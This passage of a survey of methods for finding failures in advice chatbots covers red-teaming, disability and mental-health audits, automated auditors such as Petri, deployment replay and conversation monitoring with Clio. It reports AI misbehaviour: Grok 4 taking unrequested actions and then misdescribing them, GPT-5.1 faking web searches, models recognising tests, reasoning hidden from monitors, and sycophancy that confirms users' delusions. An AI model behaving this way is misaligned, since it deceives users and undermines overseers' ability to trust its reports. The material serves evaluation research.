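A fixed list of scenarios can still reveal unexpected failures if the testers vary it systematically. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describes a test by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, who ran each medical scenario in 16 versions that differed in details such as the patient's race or gender. ChatGPT Health showed suicide-crisis alerts inconsistently, even when users described specific plans to harm themselves.

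The instructions affect the findings too. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them in 45 ways and gave them to an AI model that played the tester, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the risk very broadly or very specifically than when the description was in between. Examples in the instructions also raised the success rate, while explicit definitions of harm lowered it. Human testers may respond differently, and the success rate measures how often attacks work, not how many kinds of failure they reveal. But their conclusion that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery" surely applies to people, because testers whose instructions mention only weapons are unlikely to test advice about minor injuries.

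### Harms that disabled people defined

Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), researchers at Microsoft, built the list of harms in *DisaBench* from open exploration. They had red-teaming specialists and disabled people try out several models. They also held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people, recruited through a network for disabled employees. In five further sessions, specialists and disabled contributors reduced the problems to twelve kinds of harm. Each kind had to be observable in models' answers and recognised as harmful by the contributors.

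The twelve kinds of failure include advice that is physically dangerous for someone with a particular disability. One model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to find out whether an egg was done. Other kinds are pity, advice to hide a disability, and worse answers once the user mentions a disability. Another is an answer that feeds a harmful habit or fear. A user who felt unsafe leaving the house asked for everything that could go wrong outside and received a thorough list, which would have earned full marks from a grader who checked only whether it was complete.

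The team then wrote 175 prompts, 81 ordinary questions and 94 designed to provoke a harmful answer, and gave them to three models. Four raters, who collectively had experience of disability, judged the 525 answers, with two raters for each answer. A fifth rater with red-teaming expertise decided the 143 cases where the two disagreed. In the final count, 23.6% of all answers were harmful, and even among answers to the ordinary questions the rate was 13.9%.

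Two automatic filters, one for harmful content in general and one for hate speech, caught only 1% and 2% of the harmful answers, so passing such filters is little reassurance to disabled users. A general red team might still have caught these harms, since a hate speech filter isn't designed to detect bad cooking advice. Kim and colleagues report that workshop participants identified the patterns that red-teaming had already revealed and added others. The paper doesn't give the number of additions, so it is unclear how much of the list came only from the workshops.

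The first two raters had disagreed about 57 of the 124 answers in the final harmful count, so nearly half the total depended on one person's decision. Raters agreed most on physical harm and stereotypes, and barely more often than chance on pity. Kim and colleagues attribute this to real differences of opinion among disabled people, which is plausible, but all three of them also rated answers, and four people are too few to represent those opinions.

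### The audit of 810 mental-health conversations

Researchers cannot ethically ask people in a manic episode to talk to chatbots until one gives dangerous advice. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI model to play the patients. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 roles by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky. The model played each role three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

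The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* describes one role in which a user in an elevated mood wonders whether sleep and medication are necessary. The simulated user had instructions to steer the conversation without revealing its aim. Each conversation ended when the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten exchanges. A second AI model graded the answers from 1 to 10 for overall concern and for specific problems such as encouraging dependence.

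Answers were most concerning for users with psychosis or mania, and they got worse as conversations went on. Some of this worsening may come from the stopping rule, because a conversation that ends at the first clear failure has its worst answer last. A separate experiment gives better evidence that earlier answers affect later ones. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one, the chatbot's later replies were less concerning throughout the five exchanges they followed.

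Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, and GPT-5 came next with 3.02. Anthropic's models had simulated the users and graded the answers, so the researchers repeated the test of Claude with an OpenAI model in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest. The nine chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, and newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok.

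The team also asked 27 clinicians to check samples, and they found most of the simulated exchanges realistic. The clinicians' ratings of concern had a correlation of 0.41 with each other and 0.49 with the AI grader's. The grader therefore agreed with a typical clinician about as well as another clinician would, which is a low standard because the clinicians often disagreed.

Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the risk. This is reasonable for the variety of failures, since real patients differ in far more ways than 30 roles can capture. It is less convincing for how often failures occur, because the simulated users were trying to get a bad answer and most real users are not.

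### Experts, affected people and lay users

No study here gave the same system to all these groups under the same conditions, so any comparison has to draw on different exercises.

| Testers | What they found | What they are likely to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Misread X-rays, unsuitable treatments, missing questions about a patient's history | How patients describe symptoms and which suggestions they follow |
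| Disabled people | Pity, unsafe practical advice, answers that feed a fear | Harms outside their own experience and technical errors that sound right |
| Red-teaming specialists | Ways around safeguards, patterns across many prompts | Subtle harms that require personal or professional experience to recognise |
| Lay users | Failures caused by incomplete descriptions and wrong choices | Wrong advice that sounds convincing |

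Professional rules help experts recognise problems in replies that a layperson might like. A team at Brown University worked with mental-health practitioners to compare chatbots' behaviour with the ethical standards for therapists. Brown University's *New study* (2025) reports 15 ethical risks, including giving users a false sense of empathy, which a lonely user might rate highly.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 red-teamers, none of whom had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically for red-teaming. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers a set of medical tests as a partial substitute for such experts. The tests cover the points of view of patients, clinicians and general users.

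Lay people make unreliable graders. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes ratings in which prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording received harm scores up to 100 points apart. But lay people can reveal a failure without recognising it, as the participants in the Oxford trial did (Section 3). The researchers could measure the damage because doctors had already agreed on the right answers. The best way to test advice is probably to have lay people hold the conversations and experts grade both the answers and the users' decisions.

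### Long use, real decisions and ordinary questions

Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people, which averaged more than 20,000 messages per person. A test with ten exchanges has only 20 messages. Hiring more testers for short sessions won't reveal a failure that develops only after hundreds of messages. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues for judging how a chatbot's behaviour changes during a conversation. Red teams could apply this by having the same people return every day for several weeks.

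Testers also don't act on the advice. A doctor who tests a chatbot by asking about ibuprofen doesn't then take the tablets for three weeks. Testers have to grade the reply, so they read all of it, including any warning that a real patient might skip. Red teams can therefore find bad advice, but they can only suggest what harm would follow.

Many exercises concentrate on people who want to misuse a system. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of a Microsoft team that had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. They observe that most AI safety research assumes a hostile user, but they think the same harmful answer is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident. They recommend first identifying the harm a product could do in the setting where people will use it, then working out how that harm might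 happen. A model used to summarise patients' records, for example, needs different tests from the same model used for creative writing.

In one of the paper's five case studies, testers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm. The team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests, with examples of acceptable and risky replies. The paper uses lessons and cases to show how an experienced team works. It doesn't give counts of failures, so it doesn't show how much the team misses.

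Attacks are also easier to score than advice, and a team that reports only a success rate has little reason to study one puzzling conversation closely. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. It found that 66 reported the share of attacks that succeeded, and only 11 measured how varied the attacks were. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

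Even the success rate depends heavily on the grader. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models to eight automatic graders, and the resulting success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader rated Llama-3 as clearly more vulnerable than Llama-2, another rated Llama-2 as somewhat more vulnerable, and a human rater found little difference. Some graders counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even an obvious joke. Such a grader would score a polite answer that leaves out an urgent referral the same as a good one.

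### Does red-teaming reassure more than it measures?

Feffer and Sinha argued in 2024 that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. A company can truthfully announce that experts red-teamed its product whether they spent half an hour or two weeks on it, and whatever they were told to look for. If the testers find no failures, we can't use the rule of three (Section 5) to put a limit on the failure rate, because prompts that testers made up are not a sample of what users ask. Weilnhammer and colleagues add that human testers may settle into a few familiar strategies that don't resemble real conversations.

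Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft reply that benchmarks compare models on harms somebody has already defined, while red-teaming can find new kinds of harm and help researchers write tests for them. They also say that the work "will never be complete". They aim to use repeated rounds of testing and repair to make systems harder to break, an approach Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models.

This is a good reason to do the exercises, and DisaBench supports it, since its exploration led to tests that other developers can use. The argument gives weaker support for citing the exercises as proof of safety, because a team that expects never to finish can't take finding nothing as evidence that no failures remain. Feffer and colleagues want organisations to publish their instructions because they consider the results uninterpretable without them. For an advisory system, readers would also need to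 know who the testers were, how long they spent and which failures the developer left unrepaired.

A developer could estimate how many failures its red team misses by planting some in a test version of the system. Suppose it plants ten and the testers find four of them, along with 12 failures that nobody planted. If the testers are equally good at finding both kinds, those 12 are about 40% of the unplanted failures, so there are about 30 unplanted failures and the testers missed about 18. The true number would probably be higher, because someone had to think of the planted failures, and failures that nobody has thought of are likely to be harder to recognise.

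## Can automated search find failures that nobody thought of?

In two hours, the 46 testers at the medical AI conference recorded 32 prompts that produced harmful answers (Section 7). A program can send that many prompts in seconds and run all night. But it needs a rule for choosing what to ask next and a way to judge the replies, and both usually come from a person who already has a failure in mind. Researchers have tried to reduce that dependence in several ways. Some programs choose new prompts based on the mistakes they have already found, some compare two versions of a model without a person specifying what to compare, and others use AI models or past conversations in place of new users.

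### Following a model's mistakes

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search program, ProbeLLM, that starts from benchmark questions the target model gets wrong. It then grows a tree in which each new question branches off an earlier one. A second model, the generator, writes the new questions. In a *macro* step, the program sorts the existing questions by meaning and prompts the generator to write one on a topic unlike any of theirs. In a *micro* step, the generator changes a detail of one earlier question, such as a name. The generator can search the web and run code to work out the correct answer, and a grading model compares the target's reply with that answer.

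To decide where to branch next, the program scores each candidate question as

*p* + *β*√(log *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of new questions tried from that candidate, *p* is the share of them that the target got wrong, and *N* is the number tried from the candidate's parent. The constant *β* sets how strongly the search favours candidates it has hardly explored.

Suppose *β* is 0.5, a question about drug doses has led to 40 others, 20 of which the target got wrong, and a question about contracts has led to four, one of which it got wrong. The scores are 0.65 for drug doses and 0.74 for contracts, so the program tries contracts next, although their failure rate is only half as high. If the target gets the next contracts question right, the contracts score drops to 0.64 and the program returns to drug doses. The same rule chooses between macro and micro steps.

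A model then writes a short description of each error, and the program clusters the failures by both question and error, because clustering by question alone would only sort them by subject. For each cluster, the program gives a model some typical failures, some borderline ones and the most similar questions that the target answered correctly. The model uses these to describe the failure mode and its limits.

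Huang and colleagues ran the search on successive OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, got 75% of the generated questions wrong, and its failures formed 16 clusters. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got 29% wrong, and its failures formed five clusters, one of which concerned a fine point of a specialised kind of spectroscopy. These error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the program was looking for questions the model would get wrong.

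Some of the apparent failures were also the program's mistakes. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the sampled reference answers correct. If the other 6% or so were wrong and GPT-5.2 answered all of those questions correctly, those errors would account for about a fifth of its apparent failures. The number of clusters can also change with the model that writes the questions. GPT-5.2 had ten when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a Llama model wrote them.

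Earlier programs mostly collected individual errors. In 2022 Perez and colleagues used one language model to red-team another, and AutoDetect (2024) searched for weaknesses more generally. When Huang and colleagues tested the small model Llama-3.1-8B, 38% to 67% of AutoDetect's questions produced errors, depending on the benchmark, compared with 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's. A search can raise its error rate by finding the same weakness repeatedly, so the number of clusters the failures form is better evidence of variety. Llama's failures on the existing benchmarks formed four clusters, and those from ProbeLLM formed 19 smaller ones.

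Between 32% and 51% of the failures ProbeLLM found, depending on the target, fitted no cluster. These are worth keeping because, like the butterfly species Corbet caught only once, they may be the first examples of kinds nobody has seen. A person could read them one by one.

ProbeLLM can therefore find weak spots that are not on any list, but only those where the model gives a wrong answer to a question that has a right one. If the question were what can replace chloride and the model answered bromide, the grader would mark the answer correct.

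### Comparing two versions of a model

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it could have asked a broader question than whether the model had become sycophantic, namely how its answers had changed. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated that question:

1. Sort a large bank of prompts into groups with similar meaning, and have the old and new models answer the same prompts.
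2. For each group, show a strong model 20 answers from each version and ask it to describe how they differ.
3. Give that description to another model, along with a fresh prompt and one version's answer to it. Without knowing which version wrote the answer, this model rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits each side of the description.
4. Repeat this for 80 to 400 answers, and keep the description only if the ratings separate the two versions better than chance would.

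With 135 descriptions to test, a few would look good by luck. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the *M* descriptions from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that good by chance. It finds the largest rank *i* whose *p*-value is no more than 0.05 × *i*/*M* and accepts every description up to that rank. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted descriptions should be false.

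To test whether the method could find a known difference, the researchers told one copy of a Gemini model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or a narcissist. They tried 36 personas four times each. In every run, at least one description identified the persona from prompts on other subjects. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description. The figure was only 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model did not readily adopt that persona.

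The researchers then compared small open models before and after three real changes. The table gives the average number of accepted descriptions over three runs.

| Change to the model | Prompts about attitudes and traits (135 descriptions) | Sentence openings from Wikipedia (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
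| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The most striking result came from editing ten small facts in the model. One edit changed the city where a man named Abel Seyler lived when he died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards the model tended to describe film and television actors as political figures connected with Albania or the Soviet Union. It also turned conversations about feelings into psychological assessments with diagnoses and rating scales, and it was more likely to justify deception. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change.

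Nobody had told the program to look for Albania or for diagnoses. Of the methods in this section, this one is arguably the best at finding failures that nobody has described, and it costs about nine cents per description. A similar comparison in April 2025 might have identified flattery as the reason the testers felt that HH was "off".

The 5% limit on false descriptions is a design target. The closest result to a measured false-positive rate is the zero in the table, where the program proposed 135 differences in attitudes and traits after the Harry Potter change and accepted none. This is reassuring, but comparing a model with an exact copy of itself would be a cleaner test, because every accepted difference would be false.

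An accepted description may also be wrong in some details. It only has to help a model tell the versions apart, so the program can accept a description with one accurate clause and several doubtful ones. The number of accepted descriptions also depends on which model tells the versions apart. For the edited facts, the program accepted an average of 29.3 descriptions per prompt bank with one model, and 14.0 and 16.7 with two others.

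This method can barely detect rare changes. Suppose a new version gives an unmistakably dangerous answer 1% of the time and is otherwise identical to the old one. The ratings would then put a random pair of answers in the right order 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Pope and colleagues' formula for planning such tests implies that even a single description would need about 82,000 ratings for an 80% chance of passing.

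Comparing two versions also can't reveal a failure that both share. The earlier GG was already too sycophantic, so comparing HH with it would have shown only the flattery that HH added.

### Models that play the user

In the audit of 810 mental-health conversations (Section 7), psychiatrists wrote the patients' roles. But Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, needs only a short instruction called a *seed*. One of the built-in seeds in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* covers sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. An auditor model invents the user from the seed, writes a system prompt and talks to the target model over many turns. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for problems such as deceiving the user.

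Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds with two auditor models, producing 362 conversations with each target model, and three judges scored every conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, though both have since been replaced. Grok 4 deceived users most. It often took an action nobody had requested and then misdescribed it when asked. The scores can be used to rank models, but they don't measure how often users will encounter a problem, because they depend on how many seeds are likely to prompt it.

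Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluator (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic hoped this would make the results more credible to other companies. Version 3.0, released at the same time, lets testers modify the auditor and the target separately.

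People still think up most of the scenarios. Anthropic advises seed writers to brainstorm widely, read about real incidents and try rough drafts on several models, so a seed usually describes a failure that somebody already suspects. But the auditor improvises from the seed, and the conversation sometimes develops in unexpected ways.

An earlier Anthropic project provides some evidence that automated search can find unforeseen failures. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. The agent also found that Claude Opus 4, after enough turns of conversation with another copy of itself, very often began to express spiritual joy, a habit the researchers named "spiritual bliss". The habit was odd rather than harmful, but probably nobody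 would have thought to write a test for it beforehand.

Another agent in the same project had to work out a model's hidden goal. It succeeded only 13% of the time in a single attempt, and 42% when the researchers combined many parallel attempts. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. Separate attempts help because each can start from a different idea.

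Two related tools look for failures that somebody has already named. According to Anthropic, a researcher using Bloom, which is now part of Petri, first specifies exactly which behaviour to measure. Bloom then generates sample tests for the researcher to correct before it runs them in large numbers. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uses reinforcement learning to train "investigator" models to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. In its description in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce says the method gives a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers fit a description written in ordinary language. A tester who suspected that a model encourages people to stop taking their medicine could use either tool to find many more examples, but would have had to think of that failure without the tool's help.

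### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI gets realistic user messages in a simpler way, by reusing real ones. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders counted 20 known kinds. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

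The audit would have caught one previously undescribed failure, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and knows of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations over the period. This is only one success, and an easy one, because the behaviour was fairly common and the researchers ran the audit after the fact. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited.

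Researchers looked for new kinds of failure in real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and found none. They aimed to detect failures that occurred in at least 3 of every 100,000 replies, so they could have missed rarer ones.

Replay had mixed success at predicting known failures. When the rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparisons, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But its estimates of failure rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the real product, which OpenAI has since partly fixed.

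For advice, the main weakness is that the replay ends after one reply from the new model. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, and the user never reacts to the new one. The replay is therefore unlikely to reveal a model that slowly encourages a delusion over several weeks. The study also left out conversations with attached files, so it missed people who upload a blood test or a tenancy agreement and ask what to do.

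Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, was a usable substitute. Estimates based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

In the Oxford trial, how well simulated patients did on a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did (Section 3). Auditor models share this weakness and have others. When a seed was vague, Petri's auditor filled in details that no real user would have supplied. Version 2.0 therefore added a *realism classifier*, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. Anthropic also added more names, places and background to the seeds.

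Most attempts to measure realism focus on coding. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Petri's coding audits passed for real use only 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised that rate to 32.8%. Dish, an add-on from Meridian Labs, goes further by running the target inside the software that surrounds it in a real product.

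These improvements matter less for a chatbot that answers questions about health and relationships, because the person is the hard part to imitate. Someone could instruct an auditor to leave out a medicine or stop reading before the warning, but only if they already knew that real patients do this. Replay avoids the problem up to the last message, because real people wrote every user turn.

### Models that recognise a test

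A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will still fail its users after passing the test. To measure how easily GPT-5.2 could notice tests, Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. They also used monitors to search the original model's private reasoning for remarks about being tested or about the people or systems checking its work.

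| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions being tested | Reasoning considers the checking process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay of real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| A mathematics exam | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Replayed conversations were nearly indistinguishable from real ones by this measure, while every type of conventional test was obviously a test. Much of what made the tests recognizable was their format, such as exam-style wording. The first column shows whether the model can detect a test when asked, not whether it noticed by itself or behaved differently. The other two columns are better evidence that it noticed. The monitors also judged more often in the tests than in the replays that thoughts about being tested had affected the model's decisions.

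Petri's more realistic seeds and its classifier together cut the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested, with a median drop of 47.3%. Anthropic does not know how much they reduced unstated recognition of a test. The researchers also moved temptations to misbehave later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material so that they would look less planted, but some models then failed to notice them. A lower misbehaviour score could therefore mean only that the model had missed the temptation.

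None of these studies measured whether models can tell a test from real use when the user asks for everyday advice. A plain question about ibuprofen probably looks the same in both cases. A simulated user who shows every symptom of mania within ten messages may be easier to spot, and a model could respond with more care than it would show a real person who reveals the same symptoms over a month.

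### What graders overlook

A grader can be very reliable when it is given the correct answer. Human reviewers agreed with ProbeLLM's grader on every sample they checked. Pope and colleagues gave a model the vaguer task of deciding whether a description matched a persona. The model agreed with one human rater 83% of the time and with the other 77% of the time, while the two raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

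A judge's agreement with people doesn't help when people would overlook the same failure. The answer about ibuprofen contained no lies, flattery or help with a crime, so a judge scoring for those would pass it. Petri's judges score a fixed set of qualities, and a transcript that scores well on all of them may still contain a new kind of failure. Anthropic used judges from three companies, which protects against the quirks of one model but less against errors that all three share. Such shared errors are common when models take exams (Section 4).

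Misses by the auditor, the target and the grader also compound. In a hypothetical audit of 362 conversations, one simulated user in five takes another medicine that matters to the advice. The target fails to ask about it in a tenth of those cases, and the grader catches 30% of the failures. The transcripts then contain about seven failures, but the grader flags only two, which a reviewer could easily dismiss as flukes.

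OpenAI's graders detect dishonest behaviour partly by reading the model's private reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. Outside testers usually can't see that reasoning. When the researchers withheld it in the WildChat experiment, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

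### Advice with no right answer

Huang and colleagues restricted ProbeLLM to questions with a verifiable answer and left open-ended ones for future work. This excludes much of what people ask chatbots, such as whether to report a colleague or forgive a parent. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher says that for many such behaviours "we don't have standards around what good behavior looks like". Transluce's tool Docent turns a rough description, such as "sycophancy", into a detailed marking scheme that human experts can criticise before anyone uses it. This makes the judgment easier to inspect, but someone still has to supply the description.

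Comparing two versions of a model requires no right answer or marking scheme, so it suits this kind of advice well. Suppose a new version tells people in unhappy marriages to leave more often than the old one. Pope and colleagues' program could detect the change without a standard for judging marriage advice. People who know about marriages would have to decide whether the change was a failure, and they would probably need some evidence of what happened to the couples.

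## What does monitoring of real conversations reveal?

After testing ends, people keep asking a chatbot for advice, and the company that runs it usually has a record of these conversations, including ones that no tester would have thought to try. The record is hard to use because people send millions of messages a day, and many of them are private. The company must also choose to search the record for problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that when puzzling emails from devoted users reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

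### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built a tool called Clio so that its staff could study how people use Claude without reading the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. It has instructions to leave out private details.
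2. A program converts one of these answers into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. A method called *k-means* sorts the conversations into a fixed number of clusters. It assigns each conversation to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the clusters settle.
4. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
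5. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
6. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.
7. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad groups to thousands of narrow ones, which an analyst can browse as a map.

In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations with known subjects, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost should not stop a large company from monitoring its conversations.

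Clio groups conversations without a preset list of categories, so it can reveal patterns that nobody was looking for. In one case it found a large cluster of conversations, from many accounts, that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic shut them down. The same method might reveal that an AI system had given a hundred thousand people the same tip about a faster road.

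The questions in the first step limit what Clio can find. If the question is what task the user wanted done, the conversation about ibuprofen is summarized as something like "advise on pain relief for a sore knee" and grouped with thousands of similar ones. The summary wouldn't record that the chatbot failed to ask about other medicines. An analyst could have Clio's model list what the chatbot should have asked in each conversation, but only after suspecting that something was missing. Clio is therefore better at finding unexpected uses than unexpected failures. The problems Tamkin and colleagues report finding with it are mostly spam, explicit role-play and other rule-breaking by users, and none is a case of bad advice.

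### How a rare failure disappears

The minimum cluster size protects privacy, but it also removes rare patterns. If the minimum is 50 conversations and the analyst samples 100,000, a failure that affects one conversation in 10,000 will appear about ten times. Clio will discard it even if the clustering has grouped all ten correctly.

For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can see the results and trace them to individual accounts. But k-means can still hide a rare failure, because it groups conversations to reduce the total squared distance between them and their cluster centres. Suppose 20 unusual conversations each lie three units from the nearest centre. Giving them their own centre would reduce the total by at most 20 × 3², or 180. Splitting a crowded cluster of 10,000 ordinary conversations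 might lower their average squared distance from 1 to 0.95, reducing the total by 500. If only one centre is available, it is therefore better used to split the crowded cluster, which leaves the 20 unusual conversations in a cluster about something else.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. They had more success using it to check Anthropic's *classifiers*, programs that flag conversations likely to break the company's rules. They had a separate model score how concerning conversations were, then looked for clusters where the scores and the flags disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

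### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

A later study that used Clio, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), asked more narrowly whether conversations with Claude might leave people worse at judging and running their own lives. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgments or actions don't reflect their own values. This definition gives three kinds of distortion, in beliefs, value judgments and actions.

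| Kind of distortion | How it could happen | Most common form in the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user comes to believe something false. | The model agrees with a doubtful belief. |
| Value judgment | The user lets the model decide what is right or wrong. | The model passes judgment on someone's character. |
| Action | The user hands over a decision or act that depends on their values. | The model writes a complete message or script. |

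Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations in which the user had malicious aims and those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each distortion in the rest from "none" to "severe". It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, dependence on it and tendency to treat it as an authority. Finally, the researchers used Clio's method to cluster and summarise the results.

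The potential for severe reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for the other two kinds were less common but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. The researchers estimate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with potential for severe reality distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

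The overall rates understate the problem for people seeking advice, because about 40% of the conversations were about software development, and less than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had that potential, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness.

### Why the study measures potential harm

A transcript rarely shows a user's values or what the user did next. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a marriage and accepts the answer may have let Claude decide, or may have decided months earlier and wanted to talk it through. Sharma and colleagues compare the situation to a visit to the doctor. Because a doctor has expert knowledge and controls access to prescription drugs, every appointment could disempower the patient, but whether it does depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's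 interests.

The researchers also searched for evidence that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user expressing regret or describing acting on a false belief. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270), but found no cases of value judgment distortion. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice often don't return to tell the chatbot.

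That is likely, but errors in the ratings could inflate the figure. If the model mistakenly found regret in one conversation in 10,000, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.018%. The researchers compared the severity ratings with people's and found that over 95% were within one level on a four-level scale, so "moderate" and "severe" counted as agreement. They describe the results as a broad picture of behaviour rather than precise estimates.

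### Messages that people regretted sending

The cluster summaries contain details that the rates leave out. In one cluster, people relied on Claude to write romantic messages across 50 to more than 100 exchanges. It supplied exact wording, emojis and instructions on timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users often sent the messages unchanged and immediately came back for the next one.

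Another summary describes about 50 cases in which people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, and some messages led to arguments, rejection or the other person blocking the user. The summary attributes to these users phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are illustrative rather than verbatim because the method is designed to keep users' exact words out of the summaries.

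A grader might have given all of those drafts full marks for tact and clarity. The failure became visible only because some users returned to the same conversation and complained. The transcripts don't include the recipients, who may have ended a relationship over words their partner didn't write or mean.

A tester working from the headings on over-reliance in the published lists would have been unlikely to check whether people regret sending a well-written text. Now that the failure has been described, a developer could test for it by asking the model for a break-up message and seeing whether it finds out what the user wants to say before writing one.

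Regret was much less common among people who had come to believe something false. In those conversations, Claude usually agreed with what the user already suspected, sometimes with emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user then built on that agreement. Claude seldom invented facts. Some users reported ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of those who acted on such beliefs kept believing them, much like the patients in the published delusion cases (Section 3).

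### Why approval is an unsafe alarm

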